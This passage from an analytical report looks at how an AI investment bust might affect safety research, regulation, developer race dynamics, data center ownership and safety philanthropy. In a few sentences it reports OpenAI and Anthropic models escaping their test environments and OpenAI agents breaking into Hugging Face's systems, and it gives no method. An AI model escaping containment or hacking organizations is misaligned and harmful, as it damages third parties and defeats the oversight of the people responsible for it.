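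The main reason to involve governments is that each company believes it would fall too far behind if it slowed down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a consensus among the leading American developers, and reports that Altman had discussed the "need" to slow AI. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), written by a critic of the company, estimates that Anthropic will end up less than a month ahead of its rivals. If it paused for six months while they continued, it would be about five months behind when it resumed. An agreement among competitors to slow down might also break US antitrust law unless the government approved it.

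A week after the statement was published, Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it and called for mandatory rules. By then it had more than 1,300 signatures, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026). He pointed to recent incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped their test environments and hacked real organizations.

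Critics give little weight to a conditional offer to slow down, because the company making it doesn't have to slow down until everyone else agrees. Anthropic had made a similar proposal in June, days after it filed confidentially to go public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that opponents have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by describing how dangerous they are.

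Offering to follow a rule if competitors do too is still a sensible way out of a prisoner's dilemma. In Gan's model, each developer would gain from a common rule but lose by following it alone, so a developer that refuses to go first could be sincere. What a company gives up before any agreement exists is better evidence of its sincerity. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and the Pentagon dispute is at least one public example. But he is not a neutral judge of his own company, and outsiders cannot see the opportunities it chose not to sacrifice.

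In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping AI development altogether as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wants developers to slow down enough to manage the risks. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. The laws would also set a pace for the most capable models and limit how fast AI may improve itself.

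Amodei defends staying near the front of the race by arguing that a leading company can pull others toward better practices. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety policies, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the policy. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

CA23 thinks this strategy amounts to racing to the most capable AI that Anthropic can still control, then using its lead to do safety research. The plan requires a lead, and one of less than a month would leave time for very little research. However, CA23 thinks Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If the technical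 problems are harder than he assumes, a modest slowdown might not be enough.

### What bankruptcy did to Character.AI

Character.AI is a small example of what can happen to an AI company's users when the company runs out of money. It offers AI companions that people can talk to, and investors once valued it at more than $1 billion. It declared bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

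Forty-two state attorneys general moved to block Character.AI from selling its users' conversations, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). People tell AI companions things they might not tell a friend, and a buyer could use those conversations to train models or target advertising.

In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, around 3% of that earlier valuation. The sale still needed a court's approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the service would continue and that the new owner would receive user data, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. The attorneys general may deserve some of the credit for that exception, but the buyer also had good reason to avoid records that might bring more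 lawsuits.

American bankruptcy law gives personal data some protection. If a sale would violate the company's privacy policy, the court can appoint an ombudsman to advise it before ruling. No similar rule requires a buyer to keep safety staff, continue testing or maintain limits on what a model will do. A new owner that paid $32 million might keep the safeguards to avoid lawsuits, or cut them to save money on moderators.

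Bankruptcy can also weaken the threat of lawsuits. Buyers in bankruptcy sales often acquire a company's assets without its old liabilities, so people harmed before the sale may have to share the proceeds with other creditors. Victims' families might win large awards and still receive only a small part of the money.

The stakes would be higher if a frontier developer failed, because its most valuable assets would include its trained models. A buyer could take the models without keeping the staff who know how they tend to fail. The buyer could also be a more careful company with a better safety team. Bankruptcy courts mainly try to recover money for creditors, so the highest bidder would have an advantage over the most careful one unless a regulator stepped in.

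### Evidence from a boom

No frontier developer has yet been through an investment bust. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Its shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, even though American stock indexes had fallen to a seven-month low (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors had become more cautious about AI in general but were still eager to fund one of its leaders.

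Most of the record therefore comes from companies with plenty of money and strong rivals. OpenAI's alleged refusals are evidence about the effects of a chip shortage, and Anthropic's policy change about the effects of competition. Character.AI did run out of money, but it was far smaller than a frontier developer and faced unusual lawsuits. None of these cases shows how a company like OpenAI would treat its safety researchers if it had to lay off a third of its staff.

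The public also hears about some decisions more than others. Researchers who resign in frustration may talk to reporters, while a safety team that gets the chips it asked for makes no news. Anthropic appears so often in the record partly because it has published unusually detailed policies and had to file a prospectus. A laboratory inside Google could lose a tenth of its safety budget without any investor or journalist finding out.

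## What analysts expect an AI bust to do to safety and policy

Analysts have to rely on judgment to predict the political effects of an AI bust, and they disagree even about whether it would help or hurt safety policy. Some expect governments to stop listening to warnings about dangerous AI once investors have lost money on it. Others expect the companies that lobby against safety rules to lose influence. Many of these predictions date from 2024 and 2025, and events have since tested some of their assumptions.

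### A bust could discredit the warnings

In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht expected a crash to hurt AI policy more than AI progress. He wrote soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and thought developers had already secured most of the money for the next few years of construction. The world would then still need good AI policy after a crash, but it would be harder to get.

He starts from the fact that nobody can invest in AI in general. Investors have to buy chips, data centers or shares in particular companies, and some of these bets conflict. For example, a few countries are building data centers to serve the whole world, while others are building their own to avoid renting abroad. The two groups cannot both be right about demand. As the losing bets become obvious, investors sell, and the public may conclude that AI itself has failed.

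Many AI policy experts earned their reputations by correctly predicting that AI would advance faster than most people thought. A crash would seem to prove them wrong. Rules against catastrophic risks would suffer most, because they make sense only to people who expect AI to become very powerful. Politicians could then win votes with anti-AI policies that largely ignore what AI can do. Leicht advised experts who had tied their case to the boom to stay quiet for a while after a crash, since explaining what they had really predicted would sound like an excuse.

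Voters were already rejecting data centers in 2026, while companies were building them at record speed, so anti-AI populism did not depend on a bust. There is also an example of the dismissal that Leicht feared. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* argues that the true risk to American jobs is the bubble, not automation. But one article is little evidence of how many lawmakers agree.

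The sell-off of autumn 2026 was a weak test of Leicht's main claim. Investment kept rising, and AI models had recently hacked real organizations, which made it harder for lawmakers to dismiss AI as hype.

If Congress passes no AI safety law in 2027, a market downturn will be only one possible reason. Before the midterm elections, Hashim reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that House Democrats would strongly oppose GAAIA, a federal AI bill, because they did not want to give Republicans a win. House Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical too.

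### It could also weaken the companies

Remmelt, a campaigner for restrictions on AI companies, sees a crash as the best opportunity to impose them. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (Remmelt, 2025) argues that executives short of money would struggle to resist a coordinated campaign, and that journalists would turn on companies they had once praised. *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (Remmelt, 2024) proposes requiring developers to design each model for stated uses, have independent auditors check its safety tests, and get approval before selling it.

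He agrees with Leicht that people would ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash. He proposes building a coalition around other complaints, but he thinks the AI safety community is poorly prepared to do this because it is insular, has few people who can bring opposing groups together, and has worked closely with the companies that potential allies want to fight.

Such coalitions had problems even during the boom. Hashim's *AI populism's safety problem* described their foundations as shaky. In primary elections in North Carolina and California, safety advocates had ended up opposing progressives who gave little weight to existential risks.

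How useful Remmelt's opportunity would be depends on which rules AI safety requires. A coalition angry about electricity bills, copyright and layoffs might limit data centers or make developers pay for harm their models cause. It would have less reason to demand tests of whether a model can deceive its developers.

Past crashes have led to both stricter and looser regulation. Congress separated commercial banking from investment banking in 1933, after a financial crisis. After the telecom crash, regulators accepted mergers they would once have blocked. This may be because bank failures threatened ordinary people's savings, while the telecom bust mainly hurt investors and employees. An AI crash that caused a deep recession would probably produce more pressure for reform than one that only ruined a few neoclouds.

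Large companies may also keep their influence. Karthik Tadepalli objected in a comment on Remmelt's essay that the US government would probably support AI companies because of competition with China. Remmelt disagreed, but said he might change his mind if support reached the scale of the CHIPS Act, the $280 billion law to promote American chipmaking and research. Hyperscalers could also pay lobbyists with profits from their other businesses, though a start-up might not be able to do so.

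### Would developers turn to useful products?

*The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) predicts that slower construction will ease the race between developers. It argues that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. As compute becomes scarcer, training new models will cost more, and each developer will have less reason to fear that a rival's spending will take its customers. Developers could then spend less on training and use more of their chips to serve users.

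Some analysts argue that customers do not need ever larger models, citing spending on Fable 5, then Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, which plateaued at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. But a model can be commercially important without bringing in much direct revenue, because developers can use their best models internally and apply what they learn to improve cheaper ones.

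The argument that slower construction would make training runs too expensive is weaker, because a typical run takes only a small part of Anthropic's compute bill. Slower construction would limit experiments more, but if the shortage affected every developer equally, being slightly ahead would still be an advantage. Each developer could still gain by moving chips from serving users to research.

MacCarthy and Klaus made their prediction in mid-November 2026, so there has been little time to test it. Anthropic paused training of its next model later that month, but the reason was safety concerns, not a lack of chips. To confirm the prediction, developers would have to publish figures showing that research was getting a smaller share of their compute.

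Any relief might also be temporary. *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026) predicts that the shortage will turn into a glut, which would make compute cheap again and remove the reason for restraint. It cites a Morgan Stanley analysis in which demand exceeds new data center capacity by 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 18 gigawatts in 2028. If that analysis is right, the glut is at least two years away.

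### Would China gain?

A bust in the US could help China, according to Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025). American companies short of money would raise prices and concentrate on rich customers and defense contracts. Chinese companies, with more varied funding and cheaper open models, could then win much of the market in the rest of the world. Countries that built Chinese AI into their infrastructure would find it expensive to switch later.

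Chatham House based this scenario partly on the belief that language models were reaching a plateau. The models improved faster in 2026, so if a bust comes soon, it will probably have another cause, such as debt or weak revenue. The rest of the argument could still hold, because American companies short of cash would have the same reason to raise prices.

Recent stock losses in China also weaken the idea that it is better protected from a crash. The STAR50, an index of leading Chinese chip and AI companies, fell by 40% between July and late October 2026, losing about $480 billion in value. The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026) quotes a Hong Kong investor who expected many companies to postpone planned share sales. Even after the fall, the index traded at around 100 times past earnings, compared with 30 times for the Nasdaq 100.

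*After the AI Bubble Crashes* (Baker, 2026) notes that in the Chinese crash, Chinese AI's share of the world market was rising even as stock prices fell. The evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models, so it leaves out most of the market, but it is still a good example of usage growing during a crash.

Traders blamed the fall partly on high prices, tax bills and possible foreign bans on Chinese equipment. It is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if American investment collapsed first. In that case, cheap Chinese models might attract customers who could no longer afford American ones. Even without a bust, some businesses were already switching to open models in 2026 to save money.

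The expected move toward defense is uncertain too. Anthropic gave up government business in 2026 rather than allow certain military and surveillance uses. But it had plenty of other customers, and a developer close to bankruptcy might have accepted the government's terms.

The effect on safety depends largely on whether a bust hits the US and China at the same time. If only American developers lost funding, the US government would probably be less willing to slow them down. If Chinese developers were also short of money and chips, both countries would have less to fear from a joint slowdown. Chatham House expects a bust to make it harder to agree on international rules, because the US would focus on military uses while China spread civilian AI abroad.

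### How a crash would reach safety research

Much independent safety research depends on donors whose fortunes come from technology companies. The nonprofit Redwood Research was among the groups asked to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Redwood had received a grant of about $36.6 million in November 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that groups like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

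The table gives the largest safety funders' estimated grants from *AI safety funder bulletin*.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
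| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Unclear |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor |

Including smaller funders, the total for 2026 is almost $1.8 billion, though some money appears twice because funders give to each other. Coefficient's $1 billion is probably also too high. Berger expects it to give away $2 billion in 2026, and about half will go to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. Giving $1 billion to AI safety would leave nothing for its other causes, such as farm animal welfare.

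Only the OpenAI Foundation's money, about 14% of the total, clearly depends on shares in a frontier developer. The true proportion is probably higher, because donors rarely publish what they own. Coefficient is exposed less directly. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) traces Moskovitz's wealth to Facebook, now Meta, and to the software company Asana. Meta earned its money before the AI boom but is now spending heavily on data centers, so its shares would probably fall in an AI crash. It is unclear how many Meta shares Moskovitz and Tuna still own.

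Coefficient is also spending fast. *Fortune* has put the couple's wealth at both $10 billion and $20 billion, so if all $2 billion in grants for 2026 came from them, they would be giving away 10–20% of their wealth. If their wealth halved, the same grants would take 20–40% of it each year, and Coefficient would soon have to make cuts.

Safety funding could become much more dependent on AI shares. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion for charity. If they gave away a tenth of that in a year, they would spend $37 billion. TNW warns that if AI shares fell, the budget for checking AI companies would fall too.

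Anthropic's share price already affects these sums. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that commitments from the company and its employees were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share and $144 billion a few days later at $87.64. Separately, the seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) bases that figure on the last private price in October. At the November public offering price, the pledge was worth $112 billion. The founders can withdraw their pledges, which Anthropic's prospectus describes as "voluntary, revocable".

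Many of these donors cannot yet protect their gifts against a crash by selling their shares. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 for most of theirs. If the shares collapsed before then, charities would receive much less money.

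Even a severe crash might leave plenty of money for AI safety. If Anthropic's shares lost two-thirds of their value, the $144 billion would become $48 billion. Paying out 10% of that a year would still provide $4.8 billion, more than twice what safety funders expect to give in 2026. But global health, animal welfare and many other causes will compete for the money, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety.

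The greater danger is that safety groups hire staff in expectation of a windfall that shrinks or arrives late. Something similar happened in 2022, when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed along with its charitable fund. People who had started safety projects because money was plentiful then had to compete for much less of it.

Layoffs could instead help AI safety. One reply to *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* on the forum LessWrong suggested that AI researchers who lost their jobs might move into safety work. Some telecom researchers did move to universities after their industry's crash. But safety groups would need money to hire these researchers, and a crash would hurt their donors at the same time. A funder that held enough cash for two years of grants could hire skilled people while few others were recruiting.

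A bust might also weaken lobbying both for and against AI safety rules, because a developer in financial trouble could easily stop its political donations. Anthropic, for example, gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

### Who would take over the data centers?

Hyperscalers are the most likely buyers of a failed neocloud's chips and buildings, because they have the cash to buy them and know how to run them. The LessWrong discussion also raised the possibility that Google, Microsoft and Amazon would use idle chips for their own AI projects or for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A crash could then give the leading developers more compute and leave fewer companies controlling it.

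Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, wants the US government to be a buyer instead. Under his plan, Congress would let federally funded research centers buy bankrupt data centers and offer public cloud computing (summarized in The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*). He would also ban companies from owning both AI software businesses and data centers. The ban would force a company like Google to split and would stop hyperscalers that develop AI from buying failed neoclouds.

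A new data center costs about $50–60 billion per gigawatt, so a one-gigawatt center bought at a fifth of its original cost would still take $10–12 billion of public money. If AI chips lose 40% of their value each year and Congress takes 18 months to approve a purchase, the chips will have lost more than half their value by then, which is a good reason to prepare the law in advance. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash*, Ramzanali wants Congress to start planning its reforms now so that it does not have to choose policies in a hurry during a crisis.

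A public cloud could reserve chips for safety researchers, who often cannot afford them. But governments are not always more cautious than companies. In its dispute with Anthropic, the US government wanted fewer limits on how it could use AI.

Developers of open models would probably rent cheap chips rather than buy data centers. At half the March 2026 rental price, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost around $80 million. This could help independent researchers study powerful models, but it would also help people who want to remove a model's safeguards, and a developer cannot recall a model that others have downloaded.

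### Could a rescue include safety conditions?

Talk of government help for the AI industry began before any crash. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the industry might need a government "backstop", according to the Revolving Door Project. She later said OpenAI was not seeking one. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that a bailout has already begun, citing government investments in AI companies, tax credits, and a $1 billion loan to reopen a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centers.

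A government has the most influence over an AI developer before it pays for a bailout. It could require the developer to give outside evaluators access, report dangerous incidents, keep its safety staff and set aside compute for testing. AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes enforceable conditions on existing support too, so the government could act before a crash. Those conditions concern the public interest broadly, but Congress could attach safety conditions in the same way.

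Such conditions would bind only the companies that needed help, so Google could ignore them if it could survive without a loan. A rescue would also keep another competitor in the race. In Gan's race model, adding a third lab made a catastrophe more likely unless all the labs followed a common rule, so saving a developer without binding its rivals could raise that risk.

Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, and Baker both urge policymakers to prepare to refuse any rescue. If the government refused, it would lose this chance to set conditions, and a bankruptcy court might sell the company's models to the highest bidder.

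New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* would automatically turn any systemically important AI or compute company that failed into a public utility, and pay for this through levies on the industry. A utility might be under less pressure to race for profit, but the proposal would still need rules on which models the utility could train and who could use them.

### Forecasts with dates

Some of these predictions can never be tested clearly. If safety rules are weak after a crash, for example, nobody can know how strong they would have been without one. It is easier to check whether a crash happens.

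In August 2024 Remmelt predicted a large fall in AI investment and a crash in AI shares within five years, both lasting at least three months. He then revised his probability six times.

| Date | Probability | Reason for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | At least 80% | Heavy spending, little revenue and no profits at major developers |
| October 2024 | At least 90% | None given |
| November 2024 | 80% | The incoming US administration's ties to technology investors |
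| February 12, 2025 | 40% | Technology leaders' influence on the US government |
| February 27, 2025 | 50% | Microsoft had canceled data center deals, and developers were still losing money |
| March 8, 2025 | 60% | OpenAI had not built a model worthy of the name GPT-5 |
| March 17, 2025 | 70% | A longer review of the evidence on both sides |

A five-year investment forecast should rarely change so much in six months, and Remmelt admitted that he had overreacted in February. He had also called annual investment of more than $600 billion unsustainable, but MacCarthy puts the 2026 capital spending of just four companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, at roughly $750 billion. The forecast runs until August 2029, so it could still come true. His collection *Preparing for an AI Market Crash* (2025) included a plan for a 2025 crash, which did not happen.

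In spring 2025 he bet $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus, an experienced trader, that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, set three conditions, of which Remmelt needed two:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

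The bet's odds implied that Remmelt had about a 17% chance of winning. He first put his chance at about 25% and later at about 12.5%, while Marcus put it at 4%. Anthropic earned nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so Remmelt could win only if both OpenAI and Nvidia met their conditions. AI chip sales are still growing, so he has almost certainly lost.

But the bet was a poor test of what Remmelt believed. He thought investors were likely to withdraw while most customers kept paying for AI, but he and Marcus could not agree on a good measure of investment. Under the terms they chose, Remmelt could have been right about an investment bust and still lost his $5,000.
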